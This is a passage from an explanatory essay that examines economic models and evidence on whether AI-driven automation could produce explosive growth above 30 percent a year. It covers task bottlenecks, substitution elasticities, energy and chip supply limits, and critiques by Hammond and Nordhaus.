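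Such a rapid rise is strong evidence that AI can take over substantial parts of research, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If agents could instantly do 46 percent of all the work in a project, and the rest took people as long as before, the project would finish about 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI's estimate also covers tasks that staff chose to give to agents, each of them short compared with a months-long research project.

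*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several things people may mean when they say AI is improving itself. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. AI has long had such a loop, as did computer chips, which engineers use to design better chips. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, which requires AI progress to speed up without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

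OpenAI's figures show a feedback loop, but detecting self-sustaining acceleration would require separating the agents' contribution from those of new chips, new data and additional staff, which have also been growing. Clancy explains in *What if we could automate invention?* that, in the model by Aghion and colleagues, rapidly accelerating growth requires machines to take over invention completely. A rise from 23 to 46 percent brings complete automation closer, but progress on the remaining tasks could then slow down.

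### From AI research to the rest of the economy

Even if AI research accelerates, rapid progress in one technology may not speed up growth in the whole economy. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while economic growth did not rise and may have fallen.

To study this, they divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and suppose that an AI improves its own cognitive abilities without limit. If production could do without physical tasks, output would explode too. The authors think it uncontroversial that it cannot, so the direct effect on production may be modest. The indirect effect could be much larger, because a superintelligent AI might also find ways to make physical work more productive:

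yearly addition to A_physical = (A_cognitive)^γ F(K, L)

A_physical and A_cognitive are productivity at physical and cognitive tasks, and F(K, L) is the capital and labor used to improve physical work. If γ is above 0, an explosion in intelligence leads to an explosion in physical productivity and therefore in output. But this equation holds only if intelligence can overcome every physical constraint. If natural laws set a maximum for A_physical, growth from this source ends when the economy reaches that maximum, however intelligent the AI becomes.

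Automation could also weaken people's incentive to do research. In another model by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation makes the previous one obsolete and has two stages, one done by machines and one by people. As machines speed up their stage, each innovation earns profits for a shorter time. In the extreme case, where innovations follow one another without delay, people earn nothing from research, so they stop doing it and growth tapers off. This problem disappears if machines can do both stages.

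Davidson returned to the question in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). His three co-authors, all economists, include Anton Korinek, who had reviewed a draft of the 2021 report. Their model connects several research sectors in a network, so that better software, for example, can make hardware research more productive. This generalizes Davidson's earlier argument that good returns in a few industries might be enough.

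The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries and automation in one sector help researchers in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Neither loop has to be strong enough alone, so the overall chance could be higher than the 50 percent that Forethought gives to software by itself.

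In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. This is a much stronger claim than any in the 2021 report because it requires so little automation outside software. For the same reason, the result is sensitive to how much improvements in software help research on materials, medicines or machines, and the past record of computing gives reason for caution. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over further tasks quickly enough. The speed required depends on how much the remaining tasks hold back everything else.

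## Whether a few tasks that resist automation would hold growth back

Tasks that AI cannot do will hold back the rest of the economy only if doing more of everything else cannot make up for them. Aghion and colleagues study this with a model in which output comes from a very large number of tasks. People do some of them and machines do the others, and automation means that machines take over a task from people. The formula is the one from the first section, with many tasks in place of capital and labor:

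Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X is the amount of each task that the economy performs. The elasticity σ now measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and Aghion and colleagues assume that it is below 1. Output then has a ceiling for as long as the amount of any group of tasks stays the same. Davidson, in the report for Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a cheese sandwich. If machines make bread and cheese very quickly but a person still has to put them together, sandwiches appear only as fast as that person works. (There would be no bottleneck if customers were happy to eat the bread and the cheese separately.)

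### An economy with two tasks

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. Each task has 100 workers, who each produce one unit. The formula reduces to 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂), so output is 100. The table shows what happens when only the first task becomes more productive.

| Productivity of the first task | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if workers can change tasks | First task's share of spending if workers can change tasks |
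|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 times higher | 182 | 231 | 24% |
| 1,000 times higher | 199.8 | 376 | 3% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 400 | 0% |

The first tenfold improvement raises output a lot, but the next hundredfold improvement adds much less. If workers can move to the second task, output can rise twice as high before it reaches a limit.

The last column shows the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When a sector's productivity rises quickly, its output becomes cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so slower sectors increasingly determine overall growth. Suppose the first task improves by 10 percent a year and the second not at all. While each task receives half of spending, the economy grows by 5 percent a year. Once the first task's share has fallen to 3 percent, the same improvement makes the economy grow by only 0.3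 percent a year.

### Why past automation did not raise growth

Machines have taken over a huge amount of work in research and production since 1900, yet growth in the most technologically advanced economies has not risen. Davidson explains this with the history of farming. When agriculture was a large part of the economy, total growth depended closely on farm productivity. Machines then made farming far more productive, but people with plenty of food want little more of it. Food became cheap, and further progress in farming now barely affects GDP. Agriculture's share of the economy would have fallen less if people had wanted ever more food, so the effect depends on preferences as well as technology.

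Aghion and colleagues show that automation can produce steady growth if machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year.

1. The share of tasks that people do shrinks at the rate θ.
2. As with research tasks in the previous section, people concentrate on fewer tasks, which here has the same effect as a workforce growing at the rate θ/(1 − σ).
3. Capital accumulates along with this effective labor, and in the long run output grows at the same rate.

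If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces 2 percent growth. After 300 years, people do 5 percent of the tasks. But in a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, labor still receives about two-thirds of income in the long run, because the tasks people do are essential and expensive.

This result holds only if the machines do not improve. If they do, either growth or capital's share of income tends to rise. To match American data more closely, Aghion and colleagues alternate 30-year periods of automation with 30-year pauses, which is rather contrived. Growth also stops being steady if automation is very fast relative to investment, because capital's share can then approach 100 percent.

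The model takes the pace of automation as given, so it can't be used to predict whether AI will change that pace. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes the pace depend on the accumulation of data. In its model, automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect even when σ is below 1, and capital eventually performs every task. Davidson accepts that if AI merely continued the old pace of automation, there would be no particular reason to expect explosive growth. He expects a different result only if AI brings the economy close to full automation.

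### If some tasks remain human

If machines can never do some essential task, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at it. Davidson doubts that any such task exists. He suggests that people have a finite set of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks, and that machines with all of these abilities could do every task that people can. If AI could do most cognitive work, society could also devote an enormous amount of thinking to the tasks that remained.

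This makes full automation plausible eventually but gives little indication of when it will happen. Davidson adds that growth can accelerate without full automation if machines take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If they take over half in the first year, two-thirds of the rest in the second and three-quarters of the rest in the third, people are left with about 4 percent of the original tasks. The machines would also have to keep improving, since output cannot keep growing faster than investment allows. Davidson claims only that this path is perhaps as plausible as one in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

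He also suggests that firms could reorganize work so that they no longer need a task that machines cannot do. Reorganization takes time, so a task can be essential for a few years but not for decades. In the model, σ would then be higher in the long run than in the short run, but Davidson does not estimate the difference.

Other tasks might remain human because customers want a person to do them. Davidson mentions carers, athletes and priests. He replies that preferences vary, and that a single group without this preference could grow explosively and eventually dominate world output. If such a group started with 1 percent of the world economy and grew by 40 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, world growth would pass 30 percent after about 18 years. This would require that the slower economies not limit the group's supply of raw materials or anything else it needs.

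Davidson also points out that, in this model, the share of GDP spent on human services would approach 100 percent. The share spent on automated tasks would approach zero, even for tasks that bring power over others, such as making weapons and controlling resources. He doubts that every government and company would accept this. If a constant fraction of spending went to automated tasks instead, the Cobb–Douglas model from the section on capital and labor would apply. With φ at −2 and machines doing nine-tenths of research, growth could keep accelerating only if human services and land together took less than 30 percent of income. A lasting preference for human services could therefore stop growth from accelerating even if it never absorbed nearly all spending.

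### A temporary boom

Even a task that always requires humans might not hold growth back for a long time to come. If human carers are at first a small part of the economy, output of everything else can grow explosively until carers receive most of the spending. How fast growth becomes depends on how quickly machines take over the other tasks and capital accumulates. How long explosive growth lasts depends on how important the human tasks are and how productive people initially are at them.

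The formula gives an upper limit on such a boom. The next table shows how much output could rise in total if the output of every other task became unlimited while people got no better at the human tasks. The figures for cases where workers change tasks are based on the assumptions that labor now receives 60 percent of income and that all workers can do the human tasks equally well.

| Share of GDP now spent on the tasks that stay human | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers change tasks | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers change tasks |
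|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 times | 6 times | 5 times | 15 times |
| 5% | 3.6 times | 43 times | 20 times | 240 times |
| 1% | 7 times | 430 times | 100 times | 6,000 times |

A 20-fold rise in output would allow at most 11 years of 30 percent growth, and a 3.6-fold rise fewer than five. The real boom would be shorter, since growth slows well before output reaches its ceiling. But a few years above 30 percent would satisfy Davidson's definition of explosive growth, which is a good reply to the claim that a single task only humans can do rules it out. The reply is weaker if humans still do a fifth of the economy's work and cannot easily change jobs.

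### Physical ceilings and new tasks

Bottlenecks could remain even if machines did everything. Aghion and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which each task has its own productivity. Computers have improved far more than power plants, partly because Carnot's theorem limits how much of an engine's heat can become useful work. If one essential task reaches such a limit, that task eventually limits total factor productivity too. Davidson calls such tasks "Baumol tasks."

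Davidson accepts that productivity must eventually reach a ceiling, but argues that a fully automated economy could still grow quickly by building more machines, as in the model with capital alone. He would also expect that, if Baumol tasks were a serious obstacle, at least one of the economy's many essential tasks would already have permanently stopped TFP growth. People have apparently managed to improve or replace such tasks.

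This history is reassuring only up to a point. At 2 percent a year, income per person rises about 19-fold in 150 years. At 30 percent, the same rise would take about 11 years, and after that output would reach levels for which we have no historical guide.

Another flaw in the model, which Davidson credits Trammell and Korinek with noticing, is that a new task can only reduce output. If 100 workers divide their time equally between two essential tasks and the economy adds a third, output falls by a third because each task gets fewer workers. In reality, people usually take up a new activity because they gain something from it. Machines might do the new activities well, or the activities might require people, so it is unclear whether this flaw makes the model too optimistic or too pessimistic about growth.

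### Weak links in American data

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) has since estimated a model of this kind from American data and used it to simulate the future. Charles Jones, one of the two Stanford economists who wrote the paper, also helped develop the original model. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links." They avoid the problem with new tasks by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

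Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for two reasons. First, published estimates of how easily capital replaces labor are mostly below 1, and one review argues for an average of 0.3. In their model, σ must be lower than this capital-labor elasticity, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. Second, chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as expected if σ is below 1.

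They also estimated how many tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge whether machines did them at various dates. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti find that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches to machines just when they become as cheap as people. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity.

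These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum difference between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. So the conclusion that machines improve much faster than people is less certain than the precise figures suggest.

### What unlimited software would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive overnight while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks receive a share s of spending, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). For software, s is about 2 percent, its share of American GDP. For cognitive work, they assume that s is half of labor's income, or a third of GDP.

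| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Even unlimited cognitive work adds less than a fifth to output if σ is 0.3. This is a good reason not to treat software capability as a measure of economic growth, but the calculation leaves out the adjustments that would follow. If the displaced workers moved to physical tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of 48 percent, with σ still at 0.3. If investment later restored the old ratio of capital to output, output would be about 2.7 times its original level. Retraining half the workforce and building that much capital would take years, but the final gain would be many times the immediate one. The calculation also ignores discoveries that cognitive machines might make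 about physical work.

### How fast growth rises in the simulations

To study changes over time, Jones and Tonetti model machines as helping with research as well as production. Better ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti set φ to −2, which assumes research gets harder at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Growth therefore reaches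 Davidson's threshold well within this century in the second scenario, but only far beyond it in the first. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect a mixture.

They also vary what happens to the last few tasks. Machines eventually do everything in one version, never do 3 percent of the tasks in another, and come ever closer to full automation in a third. In the historical scenario, growth is almost the same in all three for the next 75 years. Growth this century may therefore depend less on whether some tasks can never be automated than on how quickly machines take over the others.

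The results are sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback by a number Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of output

Here x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. In the historical scenario, people improve by 0.5 percent a year, x is 1.7 percent and output grows by 3 percent, so Φ is just under 1. Raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ to about 1.3, so growth would explode, though that could still take a long time.

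When Φ is below 1, economic growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population. In the full model, Φ is 0.95, so growth would settle at 19 percent a year if the population grew by 1 percent a year. But economic growth in this scenario eventually fades if the population stops growing, and the forecasts Davidson used suggest that population growth will nearly stop by 2100.

Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and they have. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides presented in May, Jones (2026) raises growth in the fast scenario to 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that this newer version puts that growth in 2040 and uses a σ of 0.2. A revision can thus lower σ and still make growth faster if other parameters change too.

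Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest a fixed share of output, as Aghion and colleagues did. The economist Seth Benzell called this assumption poorly grounded when he evaluated Aghion and colleagues' paper for the Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research. People save mostly from their wages while they are young, so automation that reduces labor's share of income could also reduce investment. In some of Benzell's models, this effect is strong enough to lower output in the long run.

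### How easily one task makes up for another

Economists disagree about σ partly because they measure it between different things. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, and Epoch AI's *GATE* uses 0.61. These values are all below 1, but they give noticeably higher ceilings than 0.3 does.

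Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, used the pandemic, when about a third of American workers suddenly worked online, to study how easily remote work can replace in-person work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* reports that he used values between 0.5 and 10 for the elasticity of substitution between the two, with higher values meaning easier replacement. If AI made the remote workforce a thousand times larger, output would rise about 300-fold with an elasticity of 10 but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5.

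The comment objects that the work that moved online was the best suited to it. The pandemic is therefore weak evidence about cleaning or surgery, and government spending also supported output at the time. The low value is not a safe minimum either, because it comes from a rough guess about how consumers respond to food prices.

A deeper problem is that σ can change as the economy does. The comment describes an economy of accountants and bricklayers, who both use some remote and some in-person work. Customers switch easily between the two services, so σ is high at first. But neither trade can do without in-person work, which starts to limit output as remote work becomes abundant. In one version, σ begins slightly above 10, yet output never rises beyond about 2.3 times its original level. Other versions with the same kind of bottleneck allow a 50-fold rise. The example proves that we cannot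 infer from small past changes how an economy would respond to a thousandfold change, but it does not show which response is likely.

Data on AI research have a similar problem. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 if the model counts total computing power, but about zero if it counts the number of experiments near the size of the leading models. The first estimate suggests that automated researchers could make rapid progress with the chips they have, while the second implies that they could make no progress without more large experiments.

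The blog Bayesian Investor argues that the debate should not be about σ, because σ limits growth in Jones and Tonetti's model only as long as robots can't do the scarce tasks that people still do. The blog predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical person around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. It is right about the model where the bottleneck is human labor, but its forecast depends on robots advancing as quickly as software has. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some physical tasks, such as rewiring an old building or helping a patient with dementia through the night, for at least several decades.

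## Limits the growth models leave out: regulation, materials and energy

A fully automated economy would still need permits, copper and electricity. Davidson lists several such obstacles that his models leave out. Governments might restrict the use of AI. Materials have to be mined and transported to factories, researchers have to run physical experiments, and people need time to get used to new technology. There may also be limits to how advanced technology can become or how fast any complex system can grow, and obstacles nobody has foreseen. He discusses these in a few paragraphs and says he spent very little time on them. He thinks it more likely than not that growth could reach 30 percent anyway, and gives five reasons.

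### Five reasons for doubting the limits

Strict AI regulation in most countries would not necessarily prevent explosive growth, because a single country that removed the obstacles would be enough, and any country that did so stands to gain enormously. A country with a quarter of world output that grew by 40 percent a year could push world growth past 30 percent in about seven years. But the country would have to be large or keep growing for a long time, and it would need chips and raw materials from countries that might not want to sell them. Opening a mine would also take time even without regulation.

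China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, so explosive growth would be only about three times as fast. (Davidson elsewhere gives China's peak as 8 percent, which is lower than this average, so either the two figures measure different things or one of them is wrong.) A very large country can therefore build power stations, ports and cities at that pace for four decades. But as Davidson admits, China was catching up. It could copy existing technology, import machines and sell to richer countries, and the world as a whole can't do any of these. The comparison would be closer if AI produced useful designs faster than factories could adopt them, because every country would then have a backlog of technology to copy.

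Some companies run by people grow by 30 percent a year, and people whose wealth grows that fast get used to it and want more. This suggests that neither human management nor a lack of demand would prevent such growth. But these examples don't show that the whole economy could grow at that rate, because a fast-growing company takes workers and materials from the rest of the economy. If every company tried to grow by 30 percent at once, they would compete for the same steel and electricity.

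AI workers could also work much faster than people. That would shorten design and planning, but not physical tests or the time concrete takes to harden. Anton Korinek suggested in his review that a virtual AI economy might grow by 30 percent a year while the human economy that interacts with it grows more slowly.

Bacteria can double in ten minutes under ideal conditions, and there is evidence that some plankton can double in a day. Davidson concludes only that complex systems can grow by more than 30 percent a year, and he is right. But bacteria copy a fixed design using food that is already there, and such growth has to end soon, because a single bacterium that kept doubling every ten minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than a day.

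### Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the objections

The main follow-up, a paper by Erdil and Besiroglu published in 2023 and revised in 2024, gives three arguments for explosive growth. Two, covered in earlier sections, are that output and research can reinforce each other and that the number of AI workers could grow quickly even without new technology. The third is a temporary boom like the one described in the previous section. If machines can do all but a tenth of tasks and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, output can rise up to 100-fold, which takes about 17.5 years at 30 percent growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument the least robust because the transition could take much longer.

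They then assess nine objections. They give each a verbal rating, such as "unlikely", and an appendix translates the ratings into ranges.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or another input cannot expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable for people to use it widely | 10–33% |
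| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People insist on goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit production | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulating AI is more feasible than it would have been a decade earlier, because advanced AI needs vast amounts of computing power and data. Governments could limit large training runs, forbid unsupervised AI in hospitals and courtrooms, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. But they expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation, because AI that can replace workers would have such great economic and military value. Enforcement would also get harder as better software and cheaper chips make capable AI cheaper to develop.

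Their historical example is England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up. The example is less relevant to AI because England was trying to keep technology from foreigners who wanted it, whereas countries might choose to restrict AI at home. Smuggling would not get around a domestic rule that hospitals must have doctors.

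Regulation could also keep growth below 30 percent by slowing automation without stopping it. If automation raised output 10,000-fold but took 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu raise this objection about technical delays, and reply that automation would probably take 30 to 40 years at most. They add that growth would be uneven. When tasks depend on one another, automating the last few removes the remaining bottlenecks, so growth could pass 30 percent near the end even if the average was much lower.

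They calculate how much room land and energy leave for growth. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use (another part of the paper implies ten thousand times). If each unit of output kept needing as much land as it does now, output could grow 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30 percent a year. These limits would therefore allow explosive growth but might end it quickly. The energy calculation covers how far energy use could expand, but not how fast people could build the equipment to collect the energy.

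The paper also estimates, on purely statistical grounds, a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth rises tenfold. It applies a rule for estimating rare events from few observations to the historical record. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared during that rise, the limit on how fast the human population can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu reduce the 40 percent figure, partly because the number of AI workers could grow rapidly in any case. The estimate is weak evidence anyway because it rests on a single past event.

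Their fourth objection concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Firms would not give important work to systems they couldn't trust, and people might deliberately keep major decisions for themselves. In the model, both would leave some tasks to humans. If a quarter of tasks stayed human and the elasticity was one-third, output could rise only eightfold, and they think it quite plausible that this would prevent explosive growth. Yet when they discuss customers who prefer human service, they use the same numbers to argue that growth would still be explosive if the rise took less than a decade. An eightfold rise takes about eight years at 30 percent growth, so whether growth is explosive depends on the speed of the transition, which the formula does not include.

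Given AI that can do most or all work, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. If the nine objections were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 57 percent using the most optimistic end of each range, 9 percent using the least optimistic end and about 24 percent using the middle. They reach a higher figure because they think the objections are likely to succeed or fail together. If many intelligent machines working in parallel are very good at solving problems, they will find ways around most bottlenecks, and if they are not, several bottlenecks will probably hold. This is reasonable, but it makes the overall estimate depend more on a belief about the power of intelligence than on the nine separate assessments. The paper's introduction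 also gives about even odds that such AI will both arrive and cause explosive growth. The two estimates are consistent only if such AI is almost certain to arrive or if "about even" is meant very loosely.

### Hammond's critique

Samuel Hammond responded in a November 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. He considers both reports useful as thought experiments but limited in method. He objects that explosive growth follows almost automatically once a model lets machines replace people and lets output be invested in more machines. This fairly describes most of the models in the earlier sections. His complaint that the result depends on a knife-edge condition is weaker. It applies to a model in which the exponent on capital must be exactly 1, but Erdil and Besiroglu need only 0.68, as he reports himself.

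Hammond also argues that output needs buyers, and people have limited time to consume. Someone with a garage full of cars can't drive them all. Erdil and Besiroglu had already partly answered this by arguing that, in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude. That leaves room for well over a decade of explosive growth.

Hammond is more persuasive about China. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10 percent and that single years have reached about 15 percent, so 30 percent would only double the record. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base. He compares this to a car, whose passengers survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but would not survive going from 60 to 600 in the same time. In the United States, a year of 30 percent growth would add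 about $8.7 trillion of output, or about $25,000 per person. Hammond thinks present institutions could not cope with even a fraction of that pace, so anyone who predicts explosive growth is also predicting that institutions will change, including through large violations of property rights. His argument adds a demanding condition to the forecast but does not refute it, and he gives no maximum growth rate that institutions could bear.

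Hammond's own forecast follows the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that total factor productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. Those amounts have risen only rarely, when technologies such as electricity spread. Hammond expects AI to cause another such rise, after which the percentage growth rate will decline again. He thinks the acceleration could be quite dramatic, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent. Philippon's pattern doesn't settle whether such growth is possible, because it puts no limit on the size of the next rise.

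### How fast power, chips and robots can expand

The growth of AI now provides some evidence about physical limits. Data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, according to Modern Power Systems, while total electricity demand rose by 3 percent. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that data centers will double their electricity use by 2030 and that those focused on AI will triple theirs. The trade publication Enlit puts the total for all data centers at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 950 in 2030. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25 percent a year. Despite enormous investment, then, the IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to grow more slowly than the entire economy would have to grow to meet Davidson's threshold.

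Supply bottlenecks are a bigger obstacle than money. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world spends on producing oil and natural gas, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), yet the agency has kept its forecast for 2030 close to the previous year's because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. The newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in* reports waits of five years for gas turbines, two to three years for transformers and one to two years for high-end memory chips. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would be 3.7 times as large by the time a gas turbine ordered today arrived.

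*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that America has enough electricity but can't get it to the right places. Data centers' power demand is growing 19 percent a year and the grid 2 percent, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden cited in *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026). Companies are turning to their own gas plants, but of the 70 gigawatts of capacity proposed at data centers, only 5.6 are under construction. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. Another tenfold increase by 2035 would require more electricity than all American customers now buy.

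These shortages are good evidence about the next several years, but weaker evidence about an economy in which machines build the turbines. Buyers are waiting partly because manufacturers are reluctant to add much capacity for now. Better technology also reduces the need for power. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has grown far faster than data centers' electricity use.

Investment delays slow growth more than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. They describe the effect as minor, but in one example in their appendix, delays cut the growth rate by almost 40 percent. The next table applies their formula to an economy that would grow by 30 percent a year if every investment became working equipment immediately.

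| Average delay | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 1 year | 24% |
| 3 years | 19% |
| 5 years | 16% |

To grow by 30 percent despite an average delay of three years, the economy would have to be able to grow by about 60 percent without the delay. The formula assumes that technology stays constant. If it keeps improving, such delays postpone explosive growth but don't prevent it.

The cost of robots is another uncertainty. The estimate of $15,000 for an AI worker, from the section on capital and labor, covers only computing. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at around $100,000. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, people would have to save 83 percent of output to reach 30 percent growth without better technology. With robots at $20,000, they would have to save 36 percent, which some East Asian countries have managed.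 Not every AI worker needs a body, and a robot that works day and night can replace more than one person. Erdil and Besiroglu think prices could fall a great deal as production expands, but they list the cost of capable robots as a question they could not answer.

### The pace of human and organizational change

Companies, hospitals and governments would have to reorganize to use the machines, even if there were enough of them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor presented a related view in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which places AI in the same class as electricity and the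 internet. Electricity took decades to spread through factories and homes.

In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues criticize both people who assume superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. They treat these bottlenecks as something people can ease, though slowly, and don't estimate how fast the economy could grow in the meantime. New companies built around AI might also replace those that fail to adapt, unless established interests stop them.

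Whether slow organizations would keep growth below 30 percent depends on where the delays occur. If every new drug reaches patients ten years late, the benefits start ten years later but grow just as fast. Such a delay would prevent explosive growth by 2100 only if the AI arrived near the end of the century. A delay lowers the growth rate when it occurs in every round of the feedback loop, for example when a company must wait for a permit to build each factory whose profits will pay for the next one. A three-year wait for electrical transformers could therefore slow growth more than a ten-year wait for new medicines.

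## Whether economic statistics show signs of an acceleration

One objection to the forecast of explosive growth is that if the world economy were heading for 30 percent growth a year, some part of it should already be growing that fast. During the industrial revolution, manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before total output rose noticeably. In 2021, no sector that could come to dominate the economy was growing at close to 30 percent a year. Davidson found this objection partly convincing, and it made him doubt that explosive growth would begin within two decades. But he did not know how early the signs should appear or what they would look like.

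### Nordhaus's seven tests

In the study that contains his growth model, Nordhaus tested the hypothesis that rapid progress in information technology will make the whole economy accelerate. He looked for signs of an acceleration in American data up to about 2014, though the published version of the study appeared in 2021. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital is 1.25.

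The hypothesis makes predictions that economists can check long before growth reaches 30 percent. Productivity should grow faster and faster. Capital should get cheaper at an increasing rate, and firms should accumulate it faster than output grows. Capital's share of income should rise toward 100 percent, and computers and software should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Real wages should grow faster, because in this model better machines make each remaining worker more productive.

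Five of the seven tests gave no sign of an approaching acceleration. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital moved in the predicted direction, but slowly. Extending these trends puts explosive growth around 2100, or more than a century away based on information capital. When Nordhaus repeated two of the tests with data on information capital alone, one now supported the hypothesis, without giving a date, and the other still did not. Hanson noted that in an earlier version with six predictions, four of the estimates had the opposite sign to what the model requires.

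Some of these signs would be faint even if the hypothesis were true. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, capital's share rises from 30 to 50 percent only after effective capital per worker has increased 69-fold, which takes about 44 years if it grows 10 percent a year. A slow rise in the capital share is therefore compatible with a later growth explosion, but it could also have many other causes.

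Davidson concluded that the tests lower the chance of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly change it for 2050 to 2100. He expected national statistics to give more warning than GDP, data on information technology to give more still, and data on machine learning to give the most. Nordhaus had not looked at machine learning separately. Davidson cited a forecast that the market for deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would grow by 42 percent a year between 2017 and 2023, and suggested that this might be such a warning. Many small industries grow that fast for a while without affecting the world economy, but machine learning might eventually automate much of the thinking that people do for pay.

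### The same tests in 2026

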